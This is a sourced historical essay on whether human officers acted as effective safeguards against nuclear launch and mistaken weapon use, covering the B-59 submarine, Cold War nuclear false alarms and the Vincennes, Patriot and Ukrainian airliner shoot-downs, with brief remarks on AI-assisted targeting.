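Orlov was 25 and had never been on a long submarine patrol. In his account, the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. The crew had endured the heat and explosions for about four hours when a stronger blast hit the boat. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to contact the General Staff, sent for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," Orlov remembers him shouting. Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not say that anyone refused Savitsky anything.

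In Arkhipov's account, the danger came after B-59 surfaced. An aircraft carrier, nine destroyers and several aircraft surrounded the submarine. A plane flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch, and switched on powerful searchlights just before firing its cannon. The lights blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat.

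Arkhipov then asked his audience to suppose that the captain had ordered an emergency dive at the first burst of fire. Once they were under water, he said, nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been shooting at them or beside them. He did not mention any role of his own or an order to arm the torpedo. He had reasons to leave things out, since Savitsky had died and he was answering a 1995 newspaper article on the incident that he thought slandered the navy's leaders.

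Ketov's account, given to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in 2012, includes details that Arkhipov left out. Ketov was on his own submarine at the time, so he must have heard them from others. He said that Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and tried to climb down from the conning tower, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The National Security Archive (2022) adds that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

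Plokhy also uses the recollections of Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of B-59's torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, the boat's navigator. In Peace News's summary, both say Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the boat was submerged and then changed his mind. A second alarm followed on the surface, where Leonenko also says the signalling officer got stuck in the conning tower. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the destroyer Cony, remembered the aircraft dropping incendiary devices to trigger its cameras. His captain had him flash an apology to the submarine.

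The evidence probably best fits two separate alarms, which would reconcile Orlov's account with Ketov's, but some conflicts remain. In Peace News's summary, the second alarm ends with the crew closing the torpedo tube doors, so someone must have opened them, which is hard to explain if the order never reached the torpedo officer. The Archive also notes that none of the other witnesses saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov saw it but never described it in public.

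Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Their disbelief is weaker evidence because the Archive later concluded that the commanders had tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. A draft report they prepared for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, which is to be expected whether they were hiding one or none had happened.

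The American records are better evidence for dates than for what happened inside the submarine. The deck logs of the Beale and the Cony cover the tracking, the signalling and B-59's surfacing on the evening of 27 October. They cannot confirm an order to arm a weapon, because the Americans didn't know the weapon was there. In the Archive's summary, B-59 slipped away the day after it surfaced, but American records show that destroyers were still tracking it on 28 and 29 October, and a cable of 30 October reports that it had gone deep. A longer stay on the surface would fit the slow battery recharging that Dubivko describes on B-36.

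In *Подводники в Карибском кризисе*, a Russian history of the submarines' part in the crisis, Komarov (2022) complains that the veterans' memoirs are one-sided and don't use documents, and that other published work contains a lot of conjecture. His criticism applies especially to the most famous detail of the story.

### Was there a three-officer rule?

National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) says that, as the story is "usually told", a captain could launch only with the consent of all three senior officers aboard, but notes that the details are controversial. The Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted* says, without that caveat, that the top three commanders had to agree and that Arkhipov refused. Savranskaya, who has spent years interviewing the submariners, also said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's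 order. Her view deserves weight, but the press report of it does not say what she based it on.

Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions such a rule. Orlov says only that Savitsky consulted two officers, and the instructions Arkhipov quoted leave the decision to the captain's judgment of the situation. On B-130, the obstacle was the need for permission from headquarters, which is a different safeguard.

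The officers' assignments also make a general rule of this kind doubtful. According to Dubivko, brigade commander Vitaly Agafonov sailed on B-4 and Arkhipov on B-59. Neither was on the other two boats, so a rule for the whole brigade would have needed a different third officer on those boats.

A written rule is possible but unproven. A custom is more plausible, since a Soviet captain who ignored both his political officer and the brigade's chief of staff would have had to justify himself afterwards. Later writers may also have inferred a rule from Orlov's sentence, which names three men. The Archive expects more details to emerge when Russia declassifies its documents on the submarines' mission.

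Arkhipov's rank does not settle whether he could have stopped the launch. Peace News calls him the commander of the flotilla and Savitsky's superior, but Dubivko describes him as the brigade's chief of staff, with the same naval rank as Savitsky. Savitsky commanded the boat, so unless the rule existed, Arkhipov was strictly speaking only an adviser.

Arkhipov may not have needed any authority. In Ketov's version, he won the argument by pointing out that the Americans were signalling, which Savitsky had missed. None of the witnesses cited here said that Arkhipov's rank or reputation decided the matter, although both presumably made Savitsky more willing to listen.

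### How close was a launch?

After an order to prepare a torpedo, the crew still has to ready the warhead, load and open a tube, aim at a ship and receive a further order to shoot. In Orlov's account, the torpedo officer received the order to prepare, but Orlov doesn't say how far the officer got. In Ketov's version, events stop even earlier.

Savitsky may not have intended to fire the nuclear torpedo. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges. According to Burr and Blanton, who take the story from a book by an American naval veteran, he was trying to impress his political officer. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he never intended to use the nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky's shouting sounds more sincere, but Orlov reconstructed it many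 years later.

If the Archive's description of the oral instructions is correct, firing would also have violated them. They allowed it only if the hull had a hole in it, and none of these accounts reports one on B-59. A captain who believed that war had already started might have disregarded the instructions.

Burr and Blanton think that the commanders were disciplined and unlikely to use nuclear weapons deliberately, and that an accident was the greater danger. Orlov agrees. Savranskaya (2005) takes deliberate use more seriously, concluding in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* that bad communications and failing equipment might have led captains to contemplate firing nuclear torpedoes more than once.

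The claim that Arkhipov saved the world goes back to Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, who introduced it in Havana in October 2002 with the words "the sound bite here", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. That month, the briefing he edited with Burr called Orlov's description of the order controversial. The claim also depends on one torpedo leading to a general nuclear war. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons, and its carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard, but nobody can know whether the two governments would have stopped there.

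### Why B-59 did not fire

Arkhipov was on B-59 because, as a member of the brigade's staff, he had to sail on one of its boats. He is not known to have been assigned there to oversee the torpedo. If his presence was decisive, two of the four boats sailed without an equivalent check.

A second officer in the same submarine is also a less independent check than he seems. He breathes the same air, hears the same explosions and also hears nothing from Moscow, so the same conditions can impair both officers' judgment. This is the human form of common-cause error. On B-130, the security officer assigned to protect the torpedo is said to have fainted. Arkhipov may have coped with the conditions better than Savitsky, but that was due to luck or character, which a navy can't count on.

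In the conning-tower version, Arkhipov acted on independent evidence, because he could still see the American signal lamp while Savitsky was on his way down into the boat. Orlov's underwater version is harder to explain this way, because no new information had reached the boat. In that version, Savitsky was angry, and talking to two colleagues before acting was perhaps enough to stop him.

It also helped that a torpedo stays in its tube unless people act. Every delay therefore made a launch less likely, including the one caused by a man stuck in a stairway. If the weapon had been designed to fire unless somebody intervened, the same blocked stairway could have kept an officer from stopping it.

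Savitsky could also surface without firing and keep the torpedo. His battery was flat, so he would have had to surface soon anyway. He would lose his secrecy and some pride if he was wrong about the war, but if he was right, the Americans might sink him before he could shoot. His superiors did not make surfacing an easier choice. Dubivko heard that Marshal Grechko, who took the captains' reports in Moscow, said that he would rather have sunk than surfaced.

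The B-59 case is good evidence that a colleague can restrain a frightened captain, but weak evidence that an officer would overrule a computer's warning. Arkhipov could tell Savitsky to calm down and look again, and Savitsky could see for himself that he had been wrong. An officer who doubts a warning computer cannot get it to reconsider in this way. A computer also would not have lost its temper in the heat, as Savitsky did.

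A few hours before B-59 surfaced, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane on the order of two generals, who acted without Moscow's approval and did not restrain each other. Cases like B-59 cannot show how often a second officer prevents a mistake, especially since the crew of a submarine that had fired might not have survived to describe the argument beforehand.

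## False alarms at nuclear warning centres

Officers at nuclear warning centres have several times had to decide that a computer was wrong, usually within minutes and while other parts of the command system were already reacting. The five best-known cases happened between 1960 and 1995. None of these officers held a veto in the strict sense, because a launch would have needed a further order, but they controlled the advice that reached the people who could give that order.

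### The moon over Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System reported a missile attack after its radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon. The system could give about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff quickly realised the report was false.

The United States had no working network of warning satellites yet, so nobody could check the radar against a different kind of sensor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and in popular accounts an officer at NORAD pointed this out. Who made the decision and how many minutes it took are much less certain.

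### NORAD, November 1979

By 1979 NORAD was combining satellite and radar data in its mountain headquarters in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon war room, a backup war room in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November screens at several of these centres showed a huge Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that, unlike the false warnings operators had seen before, the apparent attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

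The false warning looked real because it came from software NORAD was testing that simulated attacks. The simulation somehow moved into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. His staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests and been told there was no money.

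In the memo *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a military aide at the White House, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of a false alarm for President Carter. Brown wrote that staff at SAC and the Pentagon saw anomalies within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but neither the satellites nor the radars that should have seen the missiles showed any. Brown said that officials judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

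The National Security Archive reports that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. But NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. Brown and the NORAD officers both had reasons to present the episode favourably, so it is hard to tell which account is right. The other command posts may have recognised the alarm as false before NORAD did.

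The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the conference that would bring in the president. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Brown said nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs.

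The phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is the most dramatic part of the story and the least well supported. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Odom's notes, since declassified, cast doubt on whether the call took place, and Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

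The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a call Odom received on 3 October 1979 reporting a submarine missile off Oregon, which left him wondering how to spend his last "four or five minutes". The radar had detected a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

Hart and Goldwater investigated the next alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct them almost minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

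At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the SAC duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

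The cause was a chip that cost 46 cents. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. This happened after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own displays were normal and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

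Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, according to one of its chronologies.

The alert nevertheless lasted 33 minutes. At 2:49 the Pentagon duty officer raised the matter to a threat assessment conference, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation much too generous, since the conference set off new precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours.

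Three days later technicians ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. This time the Pentagon ended its conference four minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down 13 minutes later. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), confirms that the alarm stayed below the threat assessment level.

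Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people had done their jobs when the machines failed. Podvig draws a gloomier lesson from the same night, because the operators gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had sensor data showing no attack. He thinks a checklist option for distrusting the display might have helped. He adds that if the screen showed a sophisticated AI assessment, a call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt, because NORAD might not know how the software had produced the assessment.

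The two readings are compatible. People quickly made the right diagnosis but were slow to act on it, because their procedures told them how to escalate an alarm and gave them no easy way to drop one. The later changes fit this explanation. Before June 1980, the SAC duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data taken directly from the sensors.

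### What Stanislav Petrov did

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, the new Soviet satellite warning system. The computer reported an American missile launch with the highest level of reliability, then four more. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* gives the count as one launch followed by five.

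Accounts of what Petrov did next contradict each other, sometimes within one article. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and later that he rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction. A version on armscontrol.ru says he "took no action".

The telephone call, in which Petrov reported a false alarm, is much better supported. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian article, quotes him telling the news agency TASS that he rang after two minutes and said the computer had failed. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), which draws on his interview with the Washington Post, an alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, so silence would not have hidden the alarm.

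Petrov could not have launched anything. According to a PIR Center account that relies on a retired general, even analysing the alarm was outside his duties. A higher warning centre would have checked it against other sensors and, if they confirmed it, informed the defence minister and the supreme commander. Petrov remembered having more responsibility, and told the BBC that it was up to the duty officer to decide whether the alarm was real. In both accounts, he could at most endorse or reject the computer's report.

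His reasons also vary between interviews. Besides the small number of missiles, he found it suspicious that the alarm had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. Another group of operators told him that they had registered no missiles, although under the rules the computer's reading took precedence. Physics Today reports that ground radar showed nothing either, but it could not have detected missiles until minutes later, so this cannot have been strong evidence when he rang. He put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and had to wait 23 minutes to be sure.

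Blair thought that Soviet leaders, with a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. However, at least three more command centres stood between Petrov and any decision, and the Soviet Union still planned mainly to strike back after nuclear explosions on its own soil. On this view, a confirmed alarm would at most have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces. The retired general adds that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control system. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he personally prevented a nuclear war only if several later checks would have failed.

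### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. In the usual account, Russian radar operators thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

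The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Aides activated his nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. After several minutes of tracking, the officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

That makes it the only one of the five alarms known to have reached a head of state. It is unclear how seriously he took it, because the story depends heavily on his own remarks and later recollections. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and a single missile was an unlikely way to start a war. Five years later, Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's radar and satellite networks were breaking down, which would leave a future president with fewer ways to check an alarm.

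### What caught the errors

| Case | What the display showed | Time until staff judged it false | Evidence against the alarm | Highest level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, 1960 | A missile attack | Short; no reliable figure | Perhaps Khrushchev's visit | Uncertain |
| NORAD, 1979 | 1,400 missiles | Under 6 minutes, or more than 8 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Threat assessment conference |
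| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | From 2 to 2,020 missiles | Minutes, though the alert lasted 33 | Sensors showed nothing; screens disagreed | Threat assessment conference |
| Petrov, 1983 | 5 missiles | 2 to 5 minutes | Too few missiles; other operators saw none | General Staff, automatically |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 1 missile | Several minutes | Its path led away from Russia | President |

In both NORAD cases, people found the error by noticing that independent sensor data contradicted the warning. In 1995 the operators resolved the alarm by continuing to watch the radar that had raised it. Only Petrov's case, and possibly Thule, depended mainly on one person's judgement.

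Procedures have a mixed record in handling false alarms. In 1980, conferences let four command posts compare their screens and discover that each showed a different attack. Engineers had also given the other command posts direct feeds from some sensors, so they did not depend entirely on NORAD. But the same procedures prolonged the June alarm after everyone had stopped believing it.

The most important safeguard was that missiles stayed in their silos by default. If every officer in the American cases had frozen, none would have launched. Some precautions, however, went ahead unless somebody stopped them, and these are the closest the five cases come to testing a real veto. On 3 June a senior watch officer held the president's command plane on the ground in Washington. Nobody stopped the Pacific command plane, which took off and wasted some fuel although NORAD had already judged the warning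 false.

### How dangerous were they?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the NORAD alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system so complex. According to the Archive's summary, he argues that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape because they were reluctant to admit that the organisation itself had failed. He also argues that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

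The chip failure could well have coincided with real missile launches. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training, and one seemed to threaten North America. If the chip had failed that day, some sensors would have shown real launches, and the staff would have lost their best reason for dismissing the alarm.

*Too Close for Comfort*, a study of near misses from the London institute Chatham House, attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck and partly to individuals who disobeyed protocol. Disobedience does not explain the NORAD cases well, because nobody there is known to have disobeyed protocol. The explanation relies on cases like those of Petrov and Arkhipov, where the evidence is much more disputed.

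*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful. Tertrais judges that even the closest incidents were some distance from nuclear war. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

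The American conference records partly support the sceptics. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 on possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period went as far as a threat assessment conference, and none led to the final conference, which includes the president.

Official judgements of the danger differ, though less than they seem to. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later, GAO witnesses told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A premature reaction could mean launching bombers, which is far short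 of an attack, so the forces could have come close to one without coming close to nuclear war.

Another country might also have misread the precautions. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, complained privately of complacency about false alarms.

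The sceptics make the stronger case about how far these alarms were from a launch, but Sagan is more convincing about what to expect next time. Both sides give people much of the credit but disagree about whether the next person on duty would do as well. Petrov, the only officer on his team with a civilian education, was doubtful, and told the BBC that his superiors "were lucky it was me".

### The cases nobody can count

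Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be studied, also affects both sides. If a false alarm had caused a general nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it.

Suppose each serious false alarm had a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear war that left no historians. Out of 1,000 worlds with five alarms each, about 590 would survive. If the chance were only 1%, about 951 would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of five alarms and no war. Someone who counts survival as evidence can say it favours the lower risk, but only by about 1.6 to 1, while someone who thinks historians could not have observed anything else will say it favours neither.

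The bias is weaker for a small nuclear war, because many people would survive to study it. It also does not distort the details of each case, such as which sensors disagreed and how long people took to notice. These details are much better evidence than the fact that no war followed.

Secrecy also distorts the list. The political scientist Andrew Bennett calls the known close calls a biased and incomplete sample and expects the true number to be higher. Petrov kept quiet for ten years. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages created by its own computers, although its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year.

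The record offers the least evidence about the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack. Because all five alarms were false, they give some idea of how often people stop a false launch but none of how often they would block a warranted one. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would also have led him to reject a real five-missile strike on the Soviet leadership. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern in 1980, asking whether the controllers who had handled the bad data so well could have dealt with a real attack that came just after it.

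## Mistaken shoot-downs and AI-assisted targeting

None of the false alarms at nuclear warning centres led anyone to fire. Air-defence crews face false alarms too, often with less time and with missiles ready to launch, and some have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. In each shoot-down, at least one person could have held fire. Armed forces have recently begun using AI to suggest bombing targets, which raises the same doubts about whether human approval is an effective safeguard.

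### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily along its normal route, but the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers, that a fighter was diving towards the ship.

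| Time (GMT) | Ship's recordings (distances in nautical miles) | Control room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Only an air-traffic code from its transponder | An operator reports a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Rogers gets permission to fire at 20 miles if warnings fail |
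| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| From about 06:53:45 | Within 15 miles, still climbing | A sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 10 miles away, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet | – |

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Iranian fighters also flew from Bandar Abbas. Under standing orders, crews had to treat any unidentified aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. The crew therefore needed evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but the airliner did not answer their radio warnings. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Rogers could suspect the airliner "until proved otherwise" and that no such proof came.

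The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it would not follow a moving target unless he adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display at an individual console. The sailor who coordinated the air picture kept reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own console, and told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt them".

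Medical specialists suggested that the sailor's error could be a case of "scenario fulfillment". He was certain that an F-14 was attacking, so his mind may have rejected information that didn't fit. Three other people on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had concluded this independently or from the sailor's reports, in which case the captain was hearing the same error repeated.

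Crowe and General George Crist, who headed Central Command, disagreed about how much this error mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since even a climbing aircraft could attack. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both considered the decision to fire reasonable given what Rogers had heard.

Rogers had the authority to hold fire and had already done so when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because he had detected no radar signals like those an attacking fighter might send. By the end he had less than a minute to decide and was relying on false information. The officers around him could have looked up the correct altitude, but none of them doubted the reports enough to do so. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced man responsible for double-checking the reports.

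Crist says Rogers practised "command by negation", a naval arrangement in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. Rogers still had to turn the key to fire. But he was busy with the gunboats and had left the air picture to others, so he was poorly placed to object to it.

The Pentagon's first public account repeated some of the crew's mistakes. Crowe said that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on speed, altitude and route. The newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* says that the crew misinterpreted correct data from Aegis. Crist had censured one officer, but the U.S. Department of Defense told him in a covering memo to withdraw the censure.

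Critics have attacked both the crew's conduct and the official verdict. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its boats had started the gun battle and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. But the investigation also recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* adds that those aboard a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

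Crowe insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended redesigning its displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist wanted tests of how stress affects crews, and the Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, says in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely.

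On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident was caused in part by the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have answered Patriot's electronic challenge. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed normal to the aircrew.

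According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry also found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were much too loose for the threat from Iraq.

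The battery was also operating alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, but the ministry calls them fully trained. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Hawley thinks the Army's full course was too short. The American investigation found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

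The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire, but they had poor information, little time, and training that discouraged doubt. A minute was still enough for the safest response, which was to wait a little longer, though waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire automatically. The interceptor found no missile and instead destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

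The officer had the authority to prevent the launch, but did not realise that his order would cause one. The standby setting had temporarily changed the default from firing to not firing, and his order changed it back. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls the recommendation hindsight bias, and argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

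The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, blamed many factors besides the crews. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems. Their operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

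As in nuclear warning, real attacks are rare, so even a low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken. Patriot's two mistakes were about one for every 20,000 friendly sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly a fifth of the targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft.

Hawley had warned about such accidents in 1992. Crews had reported close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army came home proud of Patriot, then cut training and put less experienced people in the control stations. Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone is at the controls. The requirement for "positive human control", similar to the policy now in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, did little to change this.

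The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley also wants better training, and credits the Army with teaching crews after 2003 to question Patriot's classifications. But he doubts that even a well-trained person can watch a nearly automatic system for hours and then intervene correctly within a minute. He accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm anyone trying to approve every shot. His evidence suggests that using the automatic mode only when the threat requires it would work better than adding a veto to it.

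*Machine Failing* (2024), which examines both the Vincennes and the Patriot losses, traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Hawley makes the related complaint that the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and deployment, which makes it hard to correct a design after operators find its faults.

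### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iran's investigators blamed a chain of errors that began when the unit moved its launcher before dawn and failed to realign it properly.

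Binnie reports in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1, was out of alignment by 107 degrees. According to World of Aviation, the airliner was flying on a heading of 309°, but the launcher's crew saw a heading of 56°, which made it seem to approach from the south-west. The false heading equals the true one plus 107 degrees. An operator could not have discovered the error by studying the display, however carefully, because every reading had shifted by the same amount.

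The Iranian operator who shot down the Ukrainian passenger plane first reported a threat to his command and got no answer. He then fired without the order that Iranian procedure required, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). World of Aviation quotes the rule, which forbids an operator to fire if he cannot reach the coordination centre and has no order. The military had cleared the flight for departure that morning, so others in his organisation had the information he needed.

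He lacked accurate information and, unlike Rogers, the authority to fire. Under the rules, he was not to fire if he heard nothing from command. But nothing in the official account suggests that the launcher needed a code from command, as American nuclear weapons do, so the rule depended on the self-restraint of a man who thought he was under attack. He probably also had little time, though the published summaries do not say how many seconds he thought he had.

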